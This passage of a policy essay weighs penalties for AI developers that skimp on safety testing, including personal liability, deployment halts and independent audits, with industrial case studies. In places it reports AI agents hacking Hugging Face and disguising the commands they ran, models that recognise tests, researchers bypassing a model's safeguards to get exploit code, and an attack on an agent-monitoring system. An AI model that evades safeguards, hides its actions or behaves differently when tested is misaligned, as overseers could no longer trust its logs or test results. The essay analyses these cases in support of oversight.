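Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, wants a new criminal offence for companies instead. A developer would be guilty if its AI system caused serious harm, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He argues that convicting a company damages its officers' careers and reputations anyway. He does not seem to oppose punishing individuals in principle, since he helped to introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia that expose officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence kills a worker. But his offence, like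 the largest penalties in SB 1047, would not punish a careless developer whose system happened to cause no serious harm.

### Whom should the law hold responsible?

A personal penalty works best on someone who knows about a shortcut, has the power to prevent it and gains from allowing it. At most developers, no single person fits that description well.

| Person | Power over the test | Knowledge of the test | What the person should answer for |
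|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sets the budget, the launch date and the bonuses | Usually a summary | Giving testers enough time and people, and any decision to overrule them |
| Executive who signs the release | Can delay the launch, if the company allows it | Can demand the details | Checking that the tests followed the plan and that the published results are complete |
| Evaluator | Runs the test but seldom sets the schedule | The most | Deliberately falsifying or hiding results |

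Personal liability would deter least when it falls on the evaluator, who is the easiest person to blame because the logs record who ran the test. An evaluator given three days for a three-week test can only do the work badly, refuse or complain. Making evaluators liable for a poor test would punish them for a schedule their superior set.

The chief executive has the most power in the company, and the Park doctrine would let prosecutors base a conviction on that power. But a chief executive cannot check every test at a company that runs thousands. If chief executives were liable for every test, even careful executives would often be punished for other people's mistakes, and mistaken penalties weaken deterrence.

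Personal liability should fall mainly on the executive who signs the release, provided that the company gives that person the authority to delay it. A head of safety who signs but cannot delay a launch would take the blame for someone else's decision. The law could require that the signatory report to the board, have direct access to the testers and receive a bonus that does not depend on the launch date. If the chief executive overrules the signatory, the chief executive should have to sign instead.

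This would lead to different results at the three imaginary developers described at the start. The managers who reran a test to get a lower score should be held liable for deceiving the regulator, and so should the signatory if he or she knew. The engineer who forgot to switch off the model's refusals should not face a legal penalty, but the signatory might lose some pay for approving a launch without asking whether anyone had checked the set-up. Nobody should be penalised at the developer whose careful team missed something.

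### Scapegoats, silence and resignations

Companies can steer blame towards junior staff even under a well-designed law, because they hold the records, hire the lawyers who interview employees and decide whom to fire first. A written allocation of duties makes this harder because the company has to choose the responsible person before anything goes wrong. The allocation still has to match how the company actually works. The auditor required by the FRONTIER Act would help check this by assessing whether a developer had designated senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough power to do so.

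Personal liability may also make people stop putting concerns in writing. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023 after Russian hackers had broken into the company's products. The SEC quoted employees' internal warnings about weak security as evidence that the company's public statements were false. A judge dismissed most of the case, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025. Even so, AI safety researchers who followed the case might well decide to raise their concerns orally.

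If personal liability discouraged staff from writing warnings, that would be a serious loss, because written warnings help the company fix problems and help prosecutors prove them. The law can make it safer to write a warning than to stay silent. It could protect the writer from retaliation and bar regulators from using the warning against them, except to prove that they lied. The signing executive would have to answer each written objection before launch and keep both the objection and the answer. An executive who had considered a warning and given sensible reasons for going ahead would then have a better defence than one with no such record.

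This would not remove the temptation entirely. Executives could signal that they don't want objections, and staff who want promotion would withhold them. Regulators should be suspicious of a large launch with no recorded disagreement, as the FDA's inspector was of Cetero's unusually clean records.

Safety staff might also leave. Evaluators with rare skills can move to jobs improving models instead of testing them, often at the same company and without any risk of prosecution. Nobody has measured how many would leave, and the number probably depends on what they would be liable for. Few honest evaluators should fear a law against falsifying results, but the best of them would be afraid of being punished for missing a danger, because they know how much their tests can miss.

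A reasonable-care defence would protect executives as well as evaluators. The signatory could show that the testers got the time they asked for, that someone independent had checked the set-up and that the published results included the unfavourable ones. Slabe would make the company prove its precautions, because the company holds the evidence. That burden is fair for a company, and perhaps for an executive who could lose only a bonus, but it is too harsh for an executive who could go to prison. When prison is possible, prosecutors should have to prove deliberate deception.

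Deferred pay may be the most practical personal penalty for carelessly approving a launch. A developer could hold back part of an executive's bonus for several years after the launch and cancel it if an investigation found that the executive had not taken reasonable care. The regulator would not have to collect money that the executive had already spent, and a jury would not have to determine what the executive knew or intended. Losing a bonus would matter very little to founders who own billions of dollars in shares, and the threat of a ban from running an AI company would probably matter more to them.

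Indemnification rules should follow the same division. They should let a developer pay an evaluator's legal costs and any penalty for an honest mistake, because otherwise few people would take the job. They should bar the developer from replacing an executive's cancelled bonus or paying an individual's fine for deception.

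## Does stopping deployment work as a penalty?

A developer loses money every day it cannot sell its newest model, so a deployment halt may be the heaviest penalty a regulator has. In other industries, halts have made companies repair dangerous products, but it is much less clear that those companies tested more honestly afterwards. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models in June 2026, but not because the company had broken any known testing procedure, so the case is poor evidence of whether halts deter developers from cutting corners.

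### Protection or punishment

A regulator may halt a model's deployment because the model is dangerous or to punish its developer for breaking the rules. A protective halt should end once the danger has gone, however badly the developer behaved, but a punitive one could be justified even if the model is harmless.

Suppose managers fake a low score on a biology test, and a sound test later shows that the model was safe. A halt meant only to protect the public would end that day, and the company would have lost only the time the second test took. To deter future faking, the regulator would have to add a penalty, such as barring the company's next release until an outsider has checked how it tests.

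Halts take five main forms, and their costs fall on different people.

| Form | What happens | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The model waits for a sound test | The developer, since no customer depends on the model yet |
| Restricted access | Only approved customers can use the model | The developer and the customers left out |
| Suspended feature | The developer switches off one ability, such as browsing the internet | Customers who rely on that feature |
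| Withdrawal | The developer removes a model already in use | The developer and everyone who has built work around the model |
| Ban on further releases | Existing models stay, but nothing new comes out until the developer repairs its procedures | The developer |

Withdrawing a dangerous model protects the public best, but a ban on further releases is usually the better punishment because existing customers keep the models they already use. The Federal Reserve imposed a similar penalty on Wells Fargo in February 2018, after the bank's fake-accounts scandal. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until its risk management improved. Customers kept their accounts, and the Fed did not lift the cap until June 2025.

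### Why a halt can cost more than a fine

Legislators set the maximum fine in advance, so a company can budget for it. The cost of a halt to deployment depends on how much the product earns and how long the repair takes. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a developer that loses two months may return with a model that rivals have already overtaken.

A halt also avoids some weaknesses of fines. It works even on a start-up too poor to pay a fine, and it hurts the company immediately. The company can also shorten a halt by fixing the problem, which usually wouldn't cancel a fine.

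Stopping deployment deters developers only if they believe a regulator would order it, and regulators have good reasons to hesitate. A hospital or tax office that has built its software around one model may not be able to switch immediately. A halt can also weaken security, because the people who defend computer networks use the same models as attackers. The loss of Anthropic's models in June weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

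A regulator can limit this damage by halting only the newest model. Anthropic's customers, for example, could still use an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers can also limit the damage by keeping a second supplier ready. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis of the June withdrawal by the law firm Spencer Fane, advises them to consider this. The threat of a halt is more believable when customers can switch easily.

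### The enforcement pyramid

When a penalty is too severe for everyday use, the usual solution is to add milder ones below it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up step by step to a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, the suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. If the company reforms, the regulator moves back down.

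They argued that persuasion works because the company knows the regulator can impose penalties if persuasion fails. A regulator whose only power is to close a company down will rarely dare to use it, and the company knows this. Starting with persuasion also preserves the goodwill of companies that intended to comply, which an immediate penalty might destroy.

A regulator's response to an AI developer might escalate from a request to repeat a doubtful test to a public warning, a fine, a ban on new releases and, finally, withdrawal of the deployed model. This approach depends on the regulator dealing repeatedly with the same companies, which suits frontier AI because so few companies train the leading models.

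The pyramid's timing suits frontier AI less well. If a regulator spends four months on letters and warnings, the developer may have already replaced the model. Some harms, such as helping someone make a pathogen, are also irreversible, so waiting for a second offence would be reckless. The regulator therefore needs to be able to halt a dangerous model immediately, while still working up the pyramid for ordinary breaches. The research on corporate crime described earlier offers only a little support for mixing sanctions in this way.

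### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the day after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding it, then did so on 13 March, after most other major aviation authorities. The FAA let the model fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months later.

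In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and the expense of building aircraft more slowly. That is about 76 times the $243.6 million fine that was part of its later criminal settlement.

The aircraft did become safer. The flight-control software that had pushed both planes' noses down relied on a single sensor. Boeing rewrote it to compare two sensors and to limit how often and how strongly it could act. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had been eager to avoid.

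Boeing's wider conduct improved much less. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. In April Boeing told the FAA that it might have missed required inspections on the 787. The 787 programme's manager wrote to staff that several people had recorded a test as complete without doing it. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme.

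These later failures were mostly in manufacturing, while the original deception concerned how Boeing got the design approved, so they do not prove that Boeing learned nothing from the grounding. But one might have expected a loss of $18.6 billion to make a company careful in everything it did. One reason it did not may be that regulators grounded the aircraft because it had crashed, so executives could conclude that crashes are ruinous without concluding the same about misleading a regulator.

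Boeing also survived partly because its customers could not switch to Airbus, its only large rival, which had sold its competing jets years ahead. Boeing sought government help in March 2020, when the pandemic had made its position much worse, but then raised $25 billion from private investors instead. It could borrow so much partly because the Federal Reserve had promised to support the corporate debt market. The Fed's promise was an indirect rescue at most, but it shows why executives at a company that a country regards as essential may doubt that any halt would destroy it.

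After the panel blew out, the FAA tried something closer to a ban on further releases. It let the aircraft keep flying but stopped Boeing from building more than 38 a month until quality improved. It raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025.

### Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker that Toyota owns, is a closer parallel to AI evaluation because it falsified safety tests. After a whistleblower came forward, the company admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests for about 88,000 cars. On 20 December, an independent panel reported 174 further irregularities affecting 64 models, some of which Toyota sold under its own name. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbag with a timer instead of relying on the car's sensor.

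The panel blamed very tight development schedules and pressure to pass each test on the first attempt. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models that day, and the transport ministry told it not to resume until officials had confirmed that each one met the safety standards.

All of Daihatsu's Japanese car factories had stopped by 26 December, and the first did not restart until 12 February 2024. The ministry cleared the remaining models in stages until April. Daihatsu said it would compensate 423 suppliers, and economists blamed the stoppage for part of the fall in Japan's output early that year. Retests showed that most of the cars had been safe enough to sell.

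Japan combined protection with punishment. Every model had to wait for a new check, and the ministry also revoked its approval of three small truck models because it considered their falsification especially serious. A company that had merely kept poor records would have faced the delay but not the revocation.

Daihatsu then addressed the cause the panel had identified. It promised to make its standard development schedule about 1.4 times as long and to add testing staff. Toyota replaced Daihatsu's president and took over responsibility for getting small cars approved abroad. These organisational changes are more relevant to honest testing than Boeing's software changes, but nobody has published a count of how often Daihatsu's staff cheat now. It is also hard to tell how much Daihatsu reformed and how much Toyota rescued it with money and engineers. An independent carmaker might have failed,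 or might have tried harder to hide what it had done.

The stoppage offers little evidence that halts deter other companies. In 2022 the ministry had revoked approvals for engines made by Hino, another Toyota company, after Hino falsified emissions tests. Daihatsu still did not admit its own cheating until a whistleblower exposed it a year later. When the ministry asked 85 companies to check their own records in 2024, Toyota, Mazda, Honda, Suzuki and Yamaha all reported irregular tests. Some of those tests predated the Hino scandal, so the threat of a halt could not have prevented them, but the companies still did not report them until the ministry asked.

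### Europe can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission most of the steps in an enforcement pyramid. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Withdrawing a product generally means the company stops supplying it, while a recall also takes it back from people who already have it.

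The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Under the Act, the Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request.

The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts for that evaluation. But the clause on withdrawal does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore try to withdraw a model whose developer had refused to test it properly, without first proving the model was dangerous. A court would probably ask why a fine or an order to repeat the test was not enough.

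By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used this power against a frontier developer. Italy's data protection authority had already shown that halting an AI product over a breach can work. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a check on users' age. Unlike a thorough safety test, these changes were simple, and an official could verify them from a web page.

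### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

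The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

News reports differ on the government's reasons. A Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a Reuters report, says he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Both can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic likewise complained that the letter contained no specific details.

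The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

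The stated grounds do not include any claim that Anthropic skipped a test, hid a result or broke its safety framework. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, Anthropic followed the procedure and still lost its product. As the earlier arithmetic implies, even a costly halt gives developers no reason to test better if it falls equally on the careful and the careless.

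The halt changed the product quickly. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises.

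That condition could deter Anthropic from breaking its promises, since a breach might now lead to another halt. But the precise terms are secret, so other developers cannot learn from them what conduct to avoid. The case may even discourage companies from sharing the weaknesses they find, because useful work by Amazon's researchers led to Anthropic's customers losing the model for 18 days.

### A voluntary system that developers dare not refuse

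OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to limit access. On 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The main concern was again hacking ability. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI describes the limit as a short-term step and objects to making such a process permanent, because it keeps useful tools from people who defend computer systems. The government does not appear to have accused OpenAI of breaking any procedure, and the missing risk tiers that a watchdog later complained about were not a known reason for the limit.

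An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than that. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and waited until July, when the administration approved a broad launch.

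The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from the left that the voluntary system has become compulsory in practice, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument from the right in June. If they are right, the United States now has something like the approval gate needed to refuse flawed test results. But the government has not published the framework it finished in August, so a developer cannot know which tests would satisfy it or whether a careless test would delay a launch.

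### Proposals to let Washington block models

Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. A developer could challenge a block in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would tie a halt to the quality of the developer's testing. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

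Three other proposals were under discussion in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a rejected test would block release without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous.

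Anthropic has lobbied for a narrower bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, which cites Politico. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence.

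A high threshold appeals to Anthropic because it protects developers from another halt over a minor weakness. But it seriously weakens the halt as a penalty for cutting corners. A developer that faked its tests could argue that nobody had shown its model to be that dangerous, even though the lack of evidence would be the developer's own fault. Congress could fix this by letting the regulator assume that a model exceeds the threshold until the developer produces a sound test.

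State legislatures have become less willing to mandate drastic measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and that newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan dropped this requirement.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching off access. But once it has published the model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and no one can retrieve every copy. A regulator could make the developer and the main hosting websites stop offering the weights, which would slow their spread, but people who wanted them for an attack would probably find them elsewhere.

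A protective halt works on these models only before release. Afterwards the regulator can still punish the developer by blocking its next model, if the developer does business in the regulator's jurisdiction. The June case also showed that halting one company's product can leave the same ability available elsewhere. Fable 5 was withdrawn, but Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the Amazon results, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models.

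A developer that cannot sell a model may still use it internally to write code and carry out research, so the halt is a weaker penalty and the danger may remain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups have asked the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally.

A halt meant to fix weak containment, as in the Hugging Face case, should therefore cover the activity that went wrong. For example, the regulator might stop a developer from running a model with internet access but allow tests in an isolated environment. A complete ban on internal use would usually go too far, because the developer has to run the model to find out what is wrong with it.

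### Who can order a halt, and who can undo it?

Lutnick used the Commerce Department's power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly, mostly for computer chips going to China, but never for anything this broad. Anthropic got no hearing beforehand, and the letter that ended the halt set out no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department imposes another.

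Many people suspected that the June order was political. In February, the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own model as too dangerous to release. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes it less likely that the government was simply targeting Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly.

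A developer that suspects, even wrongly, that a halt depends on the president's opinion of it has reason to spend money on lobbying and to avoid criticising the government. It would have reason to improve its tests if it thought a halt depended on those instead.

In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a bipartisan group of four House members asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, whether the department had judged rival models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. These questions cover most of what a fair procedure would need, and a law could require written answers to them before a punitive halt begins. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute.

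The government should be able to stop a model immediately, before any hearing, if it has evidence of serious danger. The order should expire within, say, two weeks unless a judge who has seen the evidence, including any secret parts, agrees to extend it. A developer that had followed the rules could resume deployment as soon as the danger had passed. If the investigation found that the developer had faked a test, the regulator could seek a separate ban on further releases, but would have to prove the breach.

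## How would anyone find out that a developer had cut corners?

A regulator can't punish a shortcut it never learns about, and if it discovers few of them, it needs enormous penalties to deter the rest. In other industries, employees who spoke up and outsiders who repeated a measurement have exposed some of the worst cheating. Compulsory audits can fail badly when companies choose and pay their own auditors, but when an experiment in India changed this, auditors reported much more honestly. Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028, but it lets the developer choose the auditor.

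### What a weak test leaves behind

A developer that tests a model badly can still publish a score, and it looks just like one from a careful test. Someone reading the system card cannot tell that the testers had only three days, or that a manager ordered a second run after disliking the first result. Developers sometimes show outsiders more, but usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues.

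Even the developer may not know what happened. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. The breach came to light quickly because the victim noticed it, but a shortened biology test has no victim to notice it.

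The best evidence of a weak test is usually in the developer's records. Logs can show which version of the model was tested, whether its refusals were enabled and how many attempts it got. Staff messages can show whether a manager saw a high score before asking for a rerun. The European Commission can already demand such material, but someone still has to review it and judge whether it is credible.

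Investigators may be unable to read all of a developer's logs themselves, and the logs may be inaccurate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of what agents had thought and done, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. The disguises were all small in scale, but they mean that an investigator cannot assume a log is accurate just because no employee has changed it. Developers should store logs where neither staff nor models can alter them, and regulators should doubt any test whose logs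 are missing.

### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions cheating worked for years because the official tests took place in a laboratory. The discovery began in 2013, when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The council hoped to show that diesels sold under strict American rules were clean, so that Europe might adopt similar rules.

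A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in the laboratory. A third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road too, so the instruments were probably not at fault.

The engineers' independent measurements, published in May 2014, raised suspicion, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. American regulators then forced the company to explain the results by making clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it did, and it admitted the truth in September 2015.

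Anyone can rent released AI models, much as the engineers obtained those cars, and some outsiders test them this way. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards after the model's release. Outsiders should do at least some of their testing through ordinary accounts, so that neither the developer nor the model can easily identify them. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, since a developer could otherwise threaten them for breaking its terms of use.

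But a customer gets the model with its safeguards on, while the most important capability tests need a version that doesn't refuse. Developers also update their models, so a different score in October does not prove that the score published in July was false. A law could solve both problems by making developers keep an exact copy of each version they tested and let a regulator's testers use it. An AI test would then be easier to repeat than a road test, because the copy doesn't wear out.

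Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer wanting it to. Repeat testing could reveal that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but investigators would still need the developer's records to find out whether anyone intended this.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the plant neither chose nor paid the auditor.

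Under the old system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. So some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

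The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that the audit rule applied to. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
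- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false report of this kind, a fall of about 80%.

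Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. The change therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. That is a modest fall compared with the normal variation between plants, but it came mainly from the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The penalties had not changed, so Duflo and colleagues reasonably infer that plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn their true pollution levels.

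This is the strongest evidence in any industry considered here that better detection changes what companies do, but the four parts were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. About 30% of the plants in each group also submitted no audit in the first year. And while two competent engineers should agree on a pollution reading, two competent AI evaluators may get different scores because one is better at drawing out what a model can do. Paying AI auditors for agreement might lead them all to use the same mediocre method.

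### Illinois requires audits and California invites them

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit and must report any significant departure from the law, with the reasons for it. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

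These rules resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat more than the reforms that worked there.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on the findings? | In practice, yes | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Must anyone repeat the auditor's work? | No | Yes, for 20% of readings | No |

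Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure on auditors to be lenient. But auditors still fear that a harsh report this year will mean no contract next year, and a reputation for leniency still attracts new clients.

The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and it sends the state's attorney general a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general should be able to read the full report when deciding whether to sue, even though the developer has real secrets to protect. The audit measures compliance with a law that lets developers write most of their own rules, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework would probably pass.

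Illinois could adopt some of Gujarat's reforms without much new administration. The state will already be charging large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and appoint the auditors itself. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to have both technical knowledge of AI safety and auditing experience. If so, repeating part of the auditors' work may be more practical.

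California has so far encouraged independent assessment of AI systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one, and those that do may pay it directly at market rates. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, where people can report an auditor's misconduct, according to CalMatters.

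A developer might still want an SB 813 audit, because a court can consider it if someone later sues over harm from the model. Under the act, the audit is relevant but not conclusive. That limit is sensible because developers would otherwise have a strong reason to shop for the most lenient auditor.

California legislators have twice dropped stronger requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 813 would have created a commission and had the state write minimum safety standards, but amendments in August removed both, a change that the software industry group BSA welcomed. New York's RAISE Act requires no audits. A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in May covers outside verification of developers' compliance, but it too describes a verifier that the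 developer hires.

Audits could still miss things even with better rules on who pays for them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. They think the top two levels are not yet technically possible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days as the developer changes its systems, so an annual audit may describe a model no longer in use.

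### An inquiry on the developer's credits

An outside inquiry can depend on a developer even when it takes no fee. METR accepted no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model doing the analysis belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. It might share some of the agents' blind spots.

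OpenAI's control over access is probably a bigger problem than the credits, which METR could use only for the investigation and from which nobody there profited. OpenAI chose which dates and questions were in scope, and it excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases METR notes.

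The researchers write that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They say they knew a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's need for future access gives it a reason to please developers, much as the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the clients they hoped would pay them again the next year.

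The report was still useful. From it, the public learned that about 700 agents had joined the attack and how they coordinated it, which outsiders could hardly have discovered alone. But the report was not meant to establish whether OpenAI had been careless, and a regulator should not treat it as a substitute for an inquiry into that question.

Outside checks on developers may become more regular. Charnock and colleagues describe "embedded assessments", in which outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In a trial in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several unknown weaknesses. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter,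 and that the developer be able to redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. Until a law requires these assessments, a developer that dislikes a report can stop inviting the assessors.

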